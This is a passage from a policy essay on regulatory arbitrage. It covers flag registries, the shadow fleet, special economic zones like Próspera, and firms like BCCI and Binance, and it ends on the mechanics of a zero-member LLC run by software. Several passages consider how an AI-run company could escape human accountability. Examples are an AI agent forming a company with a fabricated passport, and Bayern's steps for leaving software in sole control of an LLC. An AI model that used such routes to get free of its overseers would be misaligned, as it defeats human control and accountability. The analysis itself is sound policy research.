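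Registries have reason to respond because a bad record brings inspections and delays to all their ships and drives careful owners elsewhere. Cyprus, an open registry, sent shipowners a 51-page analysis of its fleet's inspections and encouraged them to deal with the common defects, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026).

A single strict port would achieve less, since ships could unload at the next one. The memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports, and the members reduce this problem by sharing inspection results and bans. The method also depends on the owner wanting something inside the territory, such as a berth or, for an AI-run firm, customers.

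### Detentions and casualties

Some large open registries now have detention rates similar to those of traditional maritime countries. The rates below are calculated from the Paris MoU figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Type of register | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | National | 457 | 8 | 1.8% | White |
| Bahamas | Open | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
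| United Kingdom | National | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | Open | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | Open | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | National | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia | Open | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | Open | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Viet Nam | National | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | Black |
| Comoros | Open | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
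| Cameroon | Open | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

South Korea is on a lower list than Panama despite a lower detention rate, because its 219 inspections are too few to show with confidence that its true rate is below 7 percent. A flag's results also depend on its mix of ships. In 2025, 6.8 percent of general cargo ship inspections led to detention, compared with 2.0 percent for container ships, so a flag with many old cargo ships will look worse however well it supervises them.

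The overall detention rate in the Paris region rose from 2.94 percent in 2020 to 4.18 percent in 2025. Worldwide, detentions have risen by almost 70 percent in five years with no increase in inspections, according to a study by safety equipment suppliers that LMITAC (2026) summarises. The suppliers have an interest in that finding, and the pandemic makes the early years a poor baseline. More detentions could mean worse ships or stricter inspectors.

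Accidents are a better test of whether inspections work. The organisation that coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific region claims that falling casualty rates there, which correlate strongly with detention rates, prove that its work is effective (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). The correlation is weak proof, since better navigation equipment and newer ships would also reduce accidents. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) used data on individual ships and estimated that an inspection could cut the probability of a very serious casualty by about 5 percent. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) found that ships inspected in Sweden had 63 percent fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of that drop could be chance, because a ship inspected when it has unusually many deficiencies will tend to have fewer the next time.

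Other research suggests that some owners avoid the pressure instead of repairing their ships. Cariou and Wolff found in 2011 that ships with poor inspection records were more likely to change flag. The worst registries have also been slow to improve. The Comoros, Tanzania and Togo had the most bans from 2016 to 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and all three are still on the black list. Port state control has probably raised standards among ships that need European ports but left a market for cheap flags among ships that don't.

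### The sanctioned-oil fleet

In December 2022 Western governments barred their firms from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a price cap. Russia turned to a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) cites a broker's estimate of 1,140 such tankers in August 2025, more than 18 percent of the global oil tanker fleet.

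A tanker can load near St Petersburg, pass Denmark and Britain, and unload in India without calling at a port in any active member state of the Paris MoU. The Paris MoU acknowledges that substandard ships that only pass through coastal waters fall outside its regular system. Coastal states have much less power over a passing ship than over one in port. On Christmas Day 2024, the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged shadow tanker, damaged a power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish police boarded it, but in October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges against three of the ship's officers for lack of jurisdiction, because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.

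These ships have also changed flags quickly. One tanker has sailed as the *Kiwala*, the *Boracay* and the *Phoenix*, among other names. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) lists eight flags for it, including landlocked Mongolia's and finally Russia's, though the columnist does not vouch for every detail of its history. It also flew the flag of Benin, which had never registered it.

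Western governments pressured the registries. The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026) cites research by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, which found that Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned shadow vessels and Panama removed almost two-thirds. Many of the expelled ships then claimed flags they had no right to fly, which made them legally stateless and allowed European navies to board them. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that the British navy seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June 2026, and that Britain is trying to prove the ship's Cameroonian flag was false.

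The number of shadow vessels with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* describes the practice as still spreading, which may be true of other trades, such as Iranian oil. But 107 tankers in the Russian fleet had moved to Russia's own register since January 2025. Of these, 87 percent were already under sanctions and 56 percent had previously flown a false flag.

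The Russian flag is genuine, so navies can no longer board these ships as stateless, and Russian warships have begun escorting some tankers. The Maritime Executive reports that Russia's state shipping company owns roughly half of the ships that have moved to the Russian register. Those ships now have a stronger link to their flag state than most of the world's merchant fleet does.

*From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* argues that states may refuse to recognise the flags of countries that knowingly shelter ships breaking maritime rules. This might work against a small registry that sells its flag to sanctioned tankers, but it would be hard to reconcile with *Saiga*. Using it against Russia would mean boarding ships that the Russian navy is prepared to defend.

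## What do special economic zones add?

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different rules from those in the rest of its territory. Most zones only lower customs duties and taxes, but a few have their own commercial law, courts or regulator. A firm in one of these few can have its staff, premises and customers in the zone and still operate under light rules. Letterbox companies and flags of convenience cannot offer that combination.

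### Types of zone

| Type | What changes inside | What national law still covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade or export processing zone | Customs duties, some taxes, sometimes labour rules | Nearly everything else | Shannon, Ireland |
| Financial free zone | Civil and commercial law, courts, financial regulation | Criminal law, immigration | Dubai International Financial Centre |
| Autonomous zone | Most regulation, taxes, courts, local government | The constitution, criminal law, defence, foreign relations | Próspera, Honduras |

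UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones* counts 79 zones in 1975, and its *The Universe of Special Economic Zones (SEZs), 2018* counts 5,383 in 2018. ABRAZPE's *Special Economic Zones (SEZ)* (2026) gives a newer total of over 7,000 and attributes it to another UN agency, but UNCTAD was still using its old estimate in December 2024. Very few zones have their own courts, and the best-known of those that do are in Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Kazakhstan.

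Zeng's review of the field calls the economic results "quite mixed". Jin Wang (2013) compared Chinese cities that received zones at different times and found that the zones attracted foreign investment without displacing domestic investment, and raised wages more than they raised local living costs. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) used night-time light to measure zones in 22 emerging economies and found that fast growth was hard to sustain. Almost all of this evidence comes from zones that changed duties and taxes, so it is of little use for judging zones with their own law.

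### How a zone differs from a haven

A haven such as the British Virgin Islands mostly sells charters to firms that do business elsewhere, and those firms may fail a test of real activity like the one in *Cadbury Schweppes*. A firm in a special economic zone can pass such a test by doing business there. Other states have little ground to object, because the host state has suspended part of its own law inside its own territory.

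For example, a company could open a clinic in a Caribbean zone that lets it write its own medical rules, and treat patients who fly in from Texas. The US Food and Drug Administration has no authority over injections given there. But the company would still need the agency's approval to sell the treatment in Texas, because a zone changes only the law that applies inside it.

### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

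In 2004 the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution and exempted financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law. Federal criminal law, including the law on money laundering, still applies in them. The Dubai International Financial Centre has its own statutes, a financial regulator and an English-language court with judges from several common law countries. Abu Dhabi Global Market, which opened in 2015, applies English common law directly.

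The Dubai centre had nearly 7,000 registered companies and about 46,000 workers at the end of 2024. Banks went there for commercial law that their lawyers and counterparties already knew. They did not go to escape supervision, since the centre's regulator imposes capital and conduct rules like London's.

### The Honduran zone law

In a more ambitious attempt, the Honduran Congress first created "special development regions", based on the economist Paul Romer's idea that poor countries could build new cities under imported institutions. The Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an Italian activist account, describes how Congress dismissed four of the judges that December and in January 2013 approved a constitutional amendment allowing similar zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials.

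Under the 2013 zone law, ZEDEs remained part of Honduras and subject to national law on defence, foreign relations and elections, but they could set their own taxes, write most of their own regulations and have their own courts. A 21-member committee supervised them. The president appointed the first members and Congress ratified them, but the committee then filled its own vacancies. In thinly populated areas of certain coastal departments, a landowner could add land to a zone through a notary, without a vote in Congress. These details come from Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors' pleading against Honduras, in which they naturally emphasise how much control the state kept.

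Investor Erick Brimen and his partner Gabriel Delgado founded the zone Próspera on the island of Roatán. Honduras certified it in December 2017, and the company behind it raised over $166 million. By Brimen's count, the zone had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak.

### Próspera's menu of rules

Próspera advertises itself against the Cayman Islands and Delaware, with company registration in about 24 hours and an effective business tax of 1 percent of gross income. Its more unusual offer is a choice of regulation. According to Frazee, in *Regulatory Environment*, a guide for the zone's businesses, a firm in a regulated industry such as medicine or finance has three options:

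- It can follow the rules of Honduras or a listed foreign country as if it were operating there.
- It can write its own rules and ask the zone's authorities to approve them. They must protect people's legal rights at least as effectively as the other options.
- It can operate under common law alone. If it wrongfully injures someone, it owes three times the damage, and its owners and managers are personally liable up to their investment or last year's salary, whichever is greater.

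Every firm in Próspera must carry liability insurance, and insurers rather than public agencies do most of the inspecting. For finance, the listed countries include Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Few financial firms seem to have designed their own rulebooks, since Próspera lists only one that it has adopted.

A firm that elects Swiss rules does not come under the Swiss regulator. Rules designed for an experienced public supervisor may work less well when an insurer enforces them, although the insurer at least loses money if it misses a danger. Triple damages should deter careless firms where injuries are obvious, but would deter them less where victims cannot trace the harm to the firm or where the harm exceeds its insurance and assets.

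Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that contract and property disputes go to arbitration even if the parties' contract doesn't mention it. The default provider, the Próspera Arbitration Center, is also one of the developer's co-claimants against Honduras, so a resident in a dispute with the developer might reasonably prefer another forum.

### Repeal and the 2024 ruling

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022 but never completed the separate process of removing the zones from the constitution. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the law and the constitutional amendment invalid because they violated parts of the constitution that Congress may not change. The judges were unanimous on this but voted only eight to seven to void the zones from their creation, according to El Heraldo's *La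 PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

Próspera continued to operate. Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026, but this did not restore them. In September Próspera announced a new civil prosecutor, Alberto Hernández Franks, whose duties include enforcing the zone's rules and collecting unpaid taxes (Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026)). On 21 September the state's legal office filed a criminal complaint accusing him and another zone official of treason and usurping public functions.

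The developer proposed talks the next day and pledged to attract more than $1 billion of investment if it reached an agreement (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The head of the legal office replied that he had to enforce the ruling but would listen to the company's terms. Two years after the judgment, the zones' firms were still operating but had lost the legal regime that attracted them (La Prensa, *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal en Honduras*).

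### The claim against Honduras

Investment treaties let foreign investors take a state to arbitration instead of suing in its courts. The developer is a Delaware company, so it can use the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The agreement promises American investors fair and equitable treatment, and compensation if a state expropriates their property. The case is before a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. ICSID's member states must enforce monetary awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts.

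The zone law stated that it would stay in force for at least ten years after any repeal. The developer claims 50 years because Honduras had promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability in a separate treaty, and the American agreement requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than those of other countries.

In 2022 the developer claimed about $10.8 billion, a figure that IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still uses. By October 2025 the developer had reduced its damages claim to $1.63 billion and asked for its zone rights to be restored as the alternative. Its experts estimated that the business was worth $63.7 million and would have been worth $1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its promises. Even the smaller claim is about ten times what the company had raised, because the experts based their estimate on the business's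 expected profits.

The tribunal has not decided whether Honduras broke the agreement. In February 2025 it rejected an objection that the investors should have gone through the Honduran courts first. Honduras also argues that the dispute concerns its essential security and that Próspera was never lawfully established. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to hear these objections separately and will consider them with the merits. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, partly to protect its public finances, but the pending cases continued. According to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026), Honduras faced 14 claims and was due to rejoin on 16 August 2026.

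### The price of withdrawing a zone

The treaty doesn't stop Honduras from repealing its zone law, but it may make repeal expensive. An award of $1.63 billion would be roughly 4 percent of the country's annual output. The threat of such a claim might lead a government to keep a permissive regime it considers harmful, even before any tribunal rules. Such claims can fail, though. On 30 September 2026 another ICSID tribunal dismissed a Mexican company's $460 million claim against Honduras for lack of jurisdiction (La Prensa's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en el Ciadi* (2026)).

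The investors argue that Honduras sought them out and offered guarantees because few people would otherwise make a long-term investment there. If a new government can cancel such a guarantee without penalty, they say, it is worth nothing, and poor countries with unstable politics will find it harder to attract capital. They also point out that the Supreme Court upheld the zone law in 2014, and they object to a ruling that treats a regime more than ten years old as though it had never existed.

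Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, told La Prensa that the court may make constitutional rulings retroactive. He accepts that the investors have grounds to seek arbitration, but says nobody has expropriated their property and they must prove their loss. Fernando García, Castro's former commissioner against the zones, objects to the whole project and describes it in la diaria's *Próspera* as an attempt to create a state within another state. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, complained in 2020 that nobody had consulted them.

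The investors have a good argument for recovering money they spent in reliance on the law, but a weaker one for recovering decades of expected profit. They invested knowing that the Supreme Court had struck down a similar scheme and that Congress had then removed four judges, so the political risk was visible. It is also hard to see why one Congress should be able to bind Hondurans for 50 years through a treaty with Kuwait.

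An AI-run company might get the same protection, since the American agreement covers companies based on where they are chartered. But a state can deny its benefits to a company that outsiders own or control and that has no substantial business in another member country. It is unclear how a tribunal would apply that exception to an ownerless entity controlled by software.

### Freedom cities and zones for AI firms

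In March 2023 Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. *Wired* reported two years later that groups including the Freedom Cities Coalition, which has ties to Próspera, were lobbying his administration for cities where firms could avoid the usual federal agency approvals. Firms building on federal land would still need those approvals, and a state cannot waive them, so the most ambitious versions need an act of Congress. Congress had not passed one by the end of 2025. A later Congress could also repeal such a law more cheaply than Honduras can, because American firms cannot bring investment-treaty claims against their own government.

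Some zones already compete for AI firms. Dubai's financial centre offers them a special licence and opened an AI campus in 2024. But in 2023 it introduced data protection duties for firms that use autonomous systems, so its appeal does not depend on leaving AI unregulated. A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would go further by allowing a foreign country's law to govern data held in designated data centres in Saudi Arabia, which would in effect make a single building a legal zone.

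### Computing at sea

In 2000 a company called HavenCo began hosting servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast whose occupants claimed it was an independent country. Britain had extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform inside British waters. HavenCo attracted few customers and closed in 2008.

Building outside a country's territorial waters doesn't necessarily avoid its jurisdiction. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating home that an American bitcoin investor and his partner had occupied just outside Thailand's territorial waters.

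On the high seas, a ship full of servers would be subject to its flag state's law, like any other ship. Its owner could choose a lenient open registry, but would still need a port for repairs and fuel, and a data link to customers on land. A fixed platform on the high seas has no flag, so its status is less clear. States can still apply their laws to the people and companies that build and run it.

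### Computing in orbit

Orbital computing has begun on a small scale. In November 2025 Starcloud, an American company, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip used in AI data centres. No country can claim territory in space, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space.

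A satellite owner has less choice of registry than a shipowner. Panama can register a ship built anywhere, but the rules on space objects call for registration by a launching state, meaning one that launches the satellite, procures the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. Launching states must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, and they remain liable if the owner sells it abroad. They therefore have more reason to supervise than most flag states do, although their main concern is likely to be collisions and debris rather than what the software on board does.

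An American company also needs a US licence to launch from another country, and satellites need permission to use radio frequencies. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Police cannot easily seize a server in orbit, but the state that registered the satellite can order its operator to switch it off, and a country that hosts a ground station can cut the connection.

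## What happens to firms that claim no home country?

Authorities have usually reached firms that claim no home country by going through their customers, bankers or founders, though this has sometimes taken many years. Such a firm gains more from confusion over who should supervise it than from any one country's lenient law.

### BCCI

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its holding company and one of its two main banks had Luxembourg charters, the other main bank had a Cayman Islands charter, and its managers ran most of the business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown's 1992 report to the US Senate, explains why nobody supervised the whole group. Luxembourg did not supervise BCCI because the group did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed.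 The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank, and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands.

For years one auditor checked BCCI's Luxembourg side and another its Cayman side, so no outsider could see the group's overall position. John Heimann noticed this in the 1970s, when he was New York's chief bank regulator, and stopped a man backed by BCCI from buying a bank there. BCCI later secretly acquired American banks through nominees.

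In the spring of 1990 the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England tried to save BCCI with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family were the majority shareholders, and let it move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi. The move put documents and witnesses out of the reach of British and American investigators. BCCI had about a million depositors at the time. It closed on 5 July 1991, when the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was close to indicting it. Kerry and Brown credit him, rather than any bank supervisor, with bringing it down.

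Much of what BCCI did was criminal, but choosing those charters was not, and the charters helped to hide the crimes.

### Consolidated supervision

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, responded a year later. It cannot make law, so its members simply agreed on what they would expect of each other. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) tells a host country what to check before it admits a foreign bank:

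- A home supervisor sees and verifies the accounts of the whole group, and can forbid structures that hinder supervision.
- The home supervisor has agreed to the expansion.
- Each supervisor can gather information from the bank's offices in the other's territory.

If a bank fails these checks and its home supervisor isn't working to fix the problems, the host should either keep the bank out or take full responsibility for supervising its local operation. Heimann had applied roughly this rule in New York on his own initiative. As with port state control, the bank can keep its lenient charter but may lose access to the places where it wants to do business.

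A law review article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. A working group that included offshore supervisors was still dealing with problems in applying them, according to the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996). A home supervisor's oversight may also be mostly nominal, as it was for the American International Group in 2008.

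The EU went further in a 1995 directive, which required every bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office (European Parliament and Council, 1995). The National Bank of Belgium's *Central administration in Belgium* calls this law the "BCCI Directive" and interprets "head office" as the bank's real seat. Supervisors must also refuse a licence if a bank's close links, such as those to a 20 percent shareholder, would prevent them from supervising it effectively.

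Under the directive's preamble, supervisors should refuse or withdraw a licence if a firm has clearly chosen one state's law to evade stricter standards in another, where it does most of its business. Mr and Mrs Bryde had done much the same with their company, Centros, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice found no abuse. The two positions are consistent because *Centros* concerned the rules for forming a company, and a bank also needs a licence to trade. EU law now requires at least two people of suitable repute and experience to direct a bank, so a bank managed only by software could not get a licence.

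### Binance

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched in 2017 and quickly became the largest in the world. Its main company had a Cayman charter, but its founder, Changpeng Zhao, insisted that Binance had no headquarters and in 2020 described its office as wherever he was sitting. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Binance in March 2023 and described the network of companies behind the exchange as an "intentionally opaque common enterprise".

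Binance had to register with the US Treasury and run controls against money laundering because it served American customers, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. The American authorities therefore did not need to find a headquarters. Binance had announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but its staff helped the most valuable ones open new accounts through offshore companies. American users brought it more than $1.6 billion in profit between 2017 and 2022.

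In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.316 billion and accepted an outside monitor for three years. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. He had flown to Seattle from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so the authorities probably had more leverage over his business than over him.

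That leverage also depends on politics. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, and the White House described the prosecution as part of a "war on crypto", according to TRT World's *Trump pardons crypto mogul, Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao*. By mid-2026, Democratic senators were asking how closely the government still monitored Binance, after reports that the exchange had helped Iranian users evade sanctions (Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*).

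Binance has since found a home in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone that licensed it in December 2025 to run its global business from there, according to Zawya's *ADGM celebrates decade of operations with 36% surge in AUM*. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency. *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the theft as the largest on record. Binance went to an Abu Dhabi court and obtained a $6.5 billion freezing order, protection that a firm with no home country may struggle to get from any court. Varghese reports the order in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*.

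### Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run shared software and spend shared funds. Unlike Binance, which had a chief executive, many DAOs have no charter, directors or office.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 they transferred control of the software to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. Kistner told the community that if regulators asked them to comply, they would have nothing left to give up. In September 2022 the CFTC fined the two men and their company $250,000 for running an unregistered trading business, and sued the DAO for continuing it.

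The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it submitted the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's discussion forum. Several crypto industry groups objected. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, since they held tokens, and in December 2022 he ruled that the CFTC had properly served the DAO. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the token holders met this definition, so the CFTC could sue the DAO under its own name.

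Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty and a permanent trading ban and ordered the website shut down. The case shows that a group can't avoid being sued by declining to register, but it is weaker authority on who must pay. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because this could make people liable for voting on something unrelated to the violation. The reasoning also applies only where at least two persons have agreed to something, so it would not obviously cover a single AI agent that traded from its own digital wallet, with no token holders.

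### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or remove its core programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The sanctions barred Americans from using it, and six users sued.

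In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled for users of Tornado Cash on 26 November 2024. The sanctions statute lets the President block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something includes being able to keep others out. Nobody could keep others from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, and North Koreans could still use them despite the sanctions. The programs were therefore not property, and the Treasury could not block them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

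The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and it did not protect the developers. A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

An AI-run company would get little help from *Van Loon*, because its shares, bank balance and contracts are all things someone can own. The ruling matters more for software that keeps running without a company, where the government may be able to act only against the people who wrote or use it.

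### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to make countries supervise these activities themselves. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to combat money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, which cover matters such as how banks identify customers and how countries find out who owns companies.

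The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works through mutual evaluation. Officials from several countries examine another country's laws, visit it, and grade both the laws and how well they work. A country with poor grades normally has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF may put it on the grey list, which commits it to an action plan with deadlines. The black list contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take extra precautions with business from those three, and to apply countermeasures against North Korea and Iran.

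Many banks apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, although FATF does not ask them to. The EU also puts most grey-listed countries on its own high-risk list, which makes such checks compulsory for European banks. Halyard, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm, has its charter in the British Virgin Islands, which FATF grey-listed in June 2025. Its German bank might then have asked for more documents, even though nobody had accused Halyard of anything.

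Estimates of the economic effect of grey-listing vary. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund paper on 89 developing and emerging economies, found that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. That is a very large effect, and it is hard to separate from a listed country's other troubles. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used data on bank transfers and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and the study found limited evidence of any effect on trade.

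Pressure from being listed by the FATF seems to change laws. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. But the pressure is applied unevenly. The United States has never been on the grey list, even though the FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest grade in 2016 for transparency about who owns companies.

### Global Shell Games

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested what happens when someone tries to buy an anonymous company, which grades and laws do not show. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in about 180 countries. Under FATF's standards, such a firm should ask for certified proof of the customer's identity.

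The emails varied at random. Some came from a customer in a low-risk country such as Norway. Others came from someone with the profile of a corrupt official or a possible financier of terrorism, mentioned the international rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. An anonymous company was more than three times as hard to get in the tax havens as in rich countries. Among firms that specialise in setting up companies, those in the United States were laxer than those in any other country except Kenya. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering extra money made them less likely to. Firms replied less often to the apparent terrorist financiers, but some still offered them anonymous companies.

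The havens had spent years under pressure from FATF and similar bodies, which probably explains much of their better record. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some lax firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment also predates most of today's ownership registers.

### Who may see the owners

A beneficial ownership register lists the people who ultimately own or control each company, usually including anyone with more than 25 percent. Congress created one for the United States in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only those formed abroad that register to do business in an American state. Delaware does not ask for owners' names when it registers a company, so companies formed there now do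 not have to name their owners to the state or federal government. Banks must still identify the people behind companies that open accounts.

In 2018 the EU opened its registers of company owners to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the European Court of Justice struck this down in a case against Luxembourg's register, because unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, closed their registers to the public within days. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, and presumes that journalists, academics and campaign groups working on financial crime have one. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into law.

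### When no human owns the company

These registers are built on the assumption that there is a human to find. If nobody owns enough of a company, under FATF's standard investigators should look for someone who controls it by other means and, failing that, identify a senior manager. Countries apply this last step differently.

| Rules | What the register shows if no human owner or controller exists |
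|---|---|
| EU, until July 2027 | A senior manager, listed as the beneficial owner |
| EU, from July 2027 | A statement that there is no beneficial owner, with reasons, and the senior managers listed separately |
| United Kingdom | A statement that the company has no registrable controller, with its directors listed separately |
| United States, for companies formed there | Nothing |

Under the older EU approach, a nominee director who fronts for an AI system would appear as the beneficial owner. The new approach is more transparent, since an investigator can at least search for companies that declare no owner, although a widely held company can make the same declaration.

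Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network argues in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that "humanless companies" may already exist unnoticed. An AI agent could form a company online with a fabricated passport, or buy one that someone else had registered. He would require every company to have at least one verified human, ideally a local resident, who is liable for it, with new checks whenever the ownership changes. Britain has begun to require directors and controllers to verify their identity, though for reasons unrelated to AI. Knobel's rule would give the police someone to question, but that person could be a paid nominee who knows little about the company.

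## Can software lawfully run a company with no human in charge?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that setting up a company with no humans does not require deception, such as the fabricated passport in Knobel's example. In his view, the limited liability company (LLC) statutes in some US states already let a person form a company, put software in control of it and leave. No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Most other kinds of company require at least one human director, though that director may do very little.

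### Three separate claims

People who argue about AI-run companies often confuse three claims. The most ambitious is that an AI system is itself a legal person, a status no US state gives AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two forms such a status could take, the fictional personhood that companies have and a legal identity like a human being's.

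A narrower claim is that an AI system may manage a legal person by holding an office such as director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL was not legally a director, because only a human or a company can be a director in Hong Kong.

The third claim is only that a company may follow an AI system's output in practice. Deep Knowledge Ventures did this when its human directors agreed to invest only if VITAL's output supported it. Any shop that lets software set its prices does the same, and the practice is lawful almost everywhere.

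Bayern defends a strong version of the third claim, in which the company's own rules require it to follow the software and no human can change those rules. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) accepts that software is not a legal person under current law. In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern uses "legal personhood" to mean only basic abilities, such as making contracts and owning property, which the software would exercise through the company.

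### The zero-member LLC

An LLC is an American form of company with limited liability and few fixed rules about how it must run. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out who decides what. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
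3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

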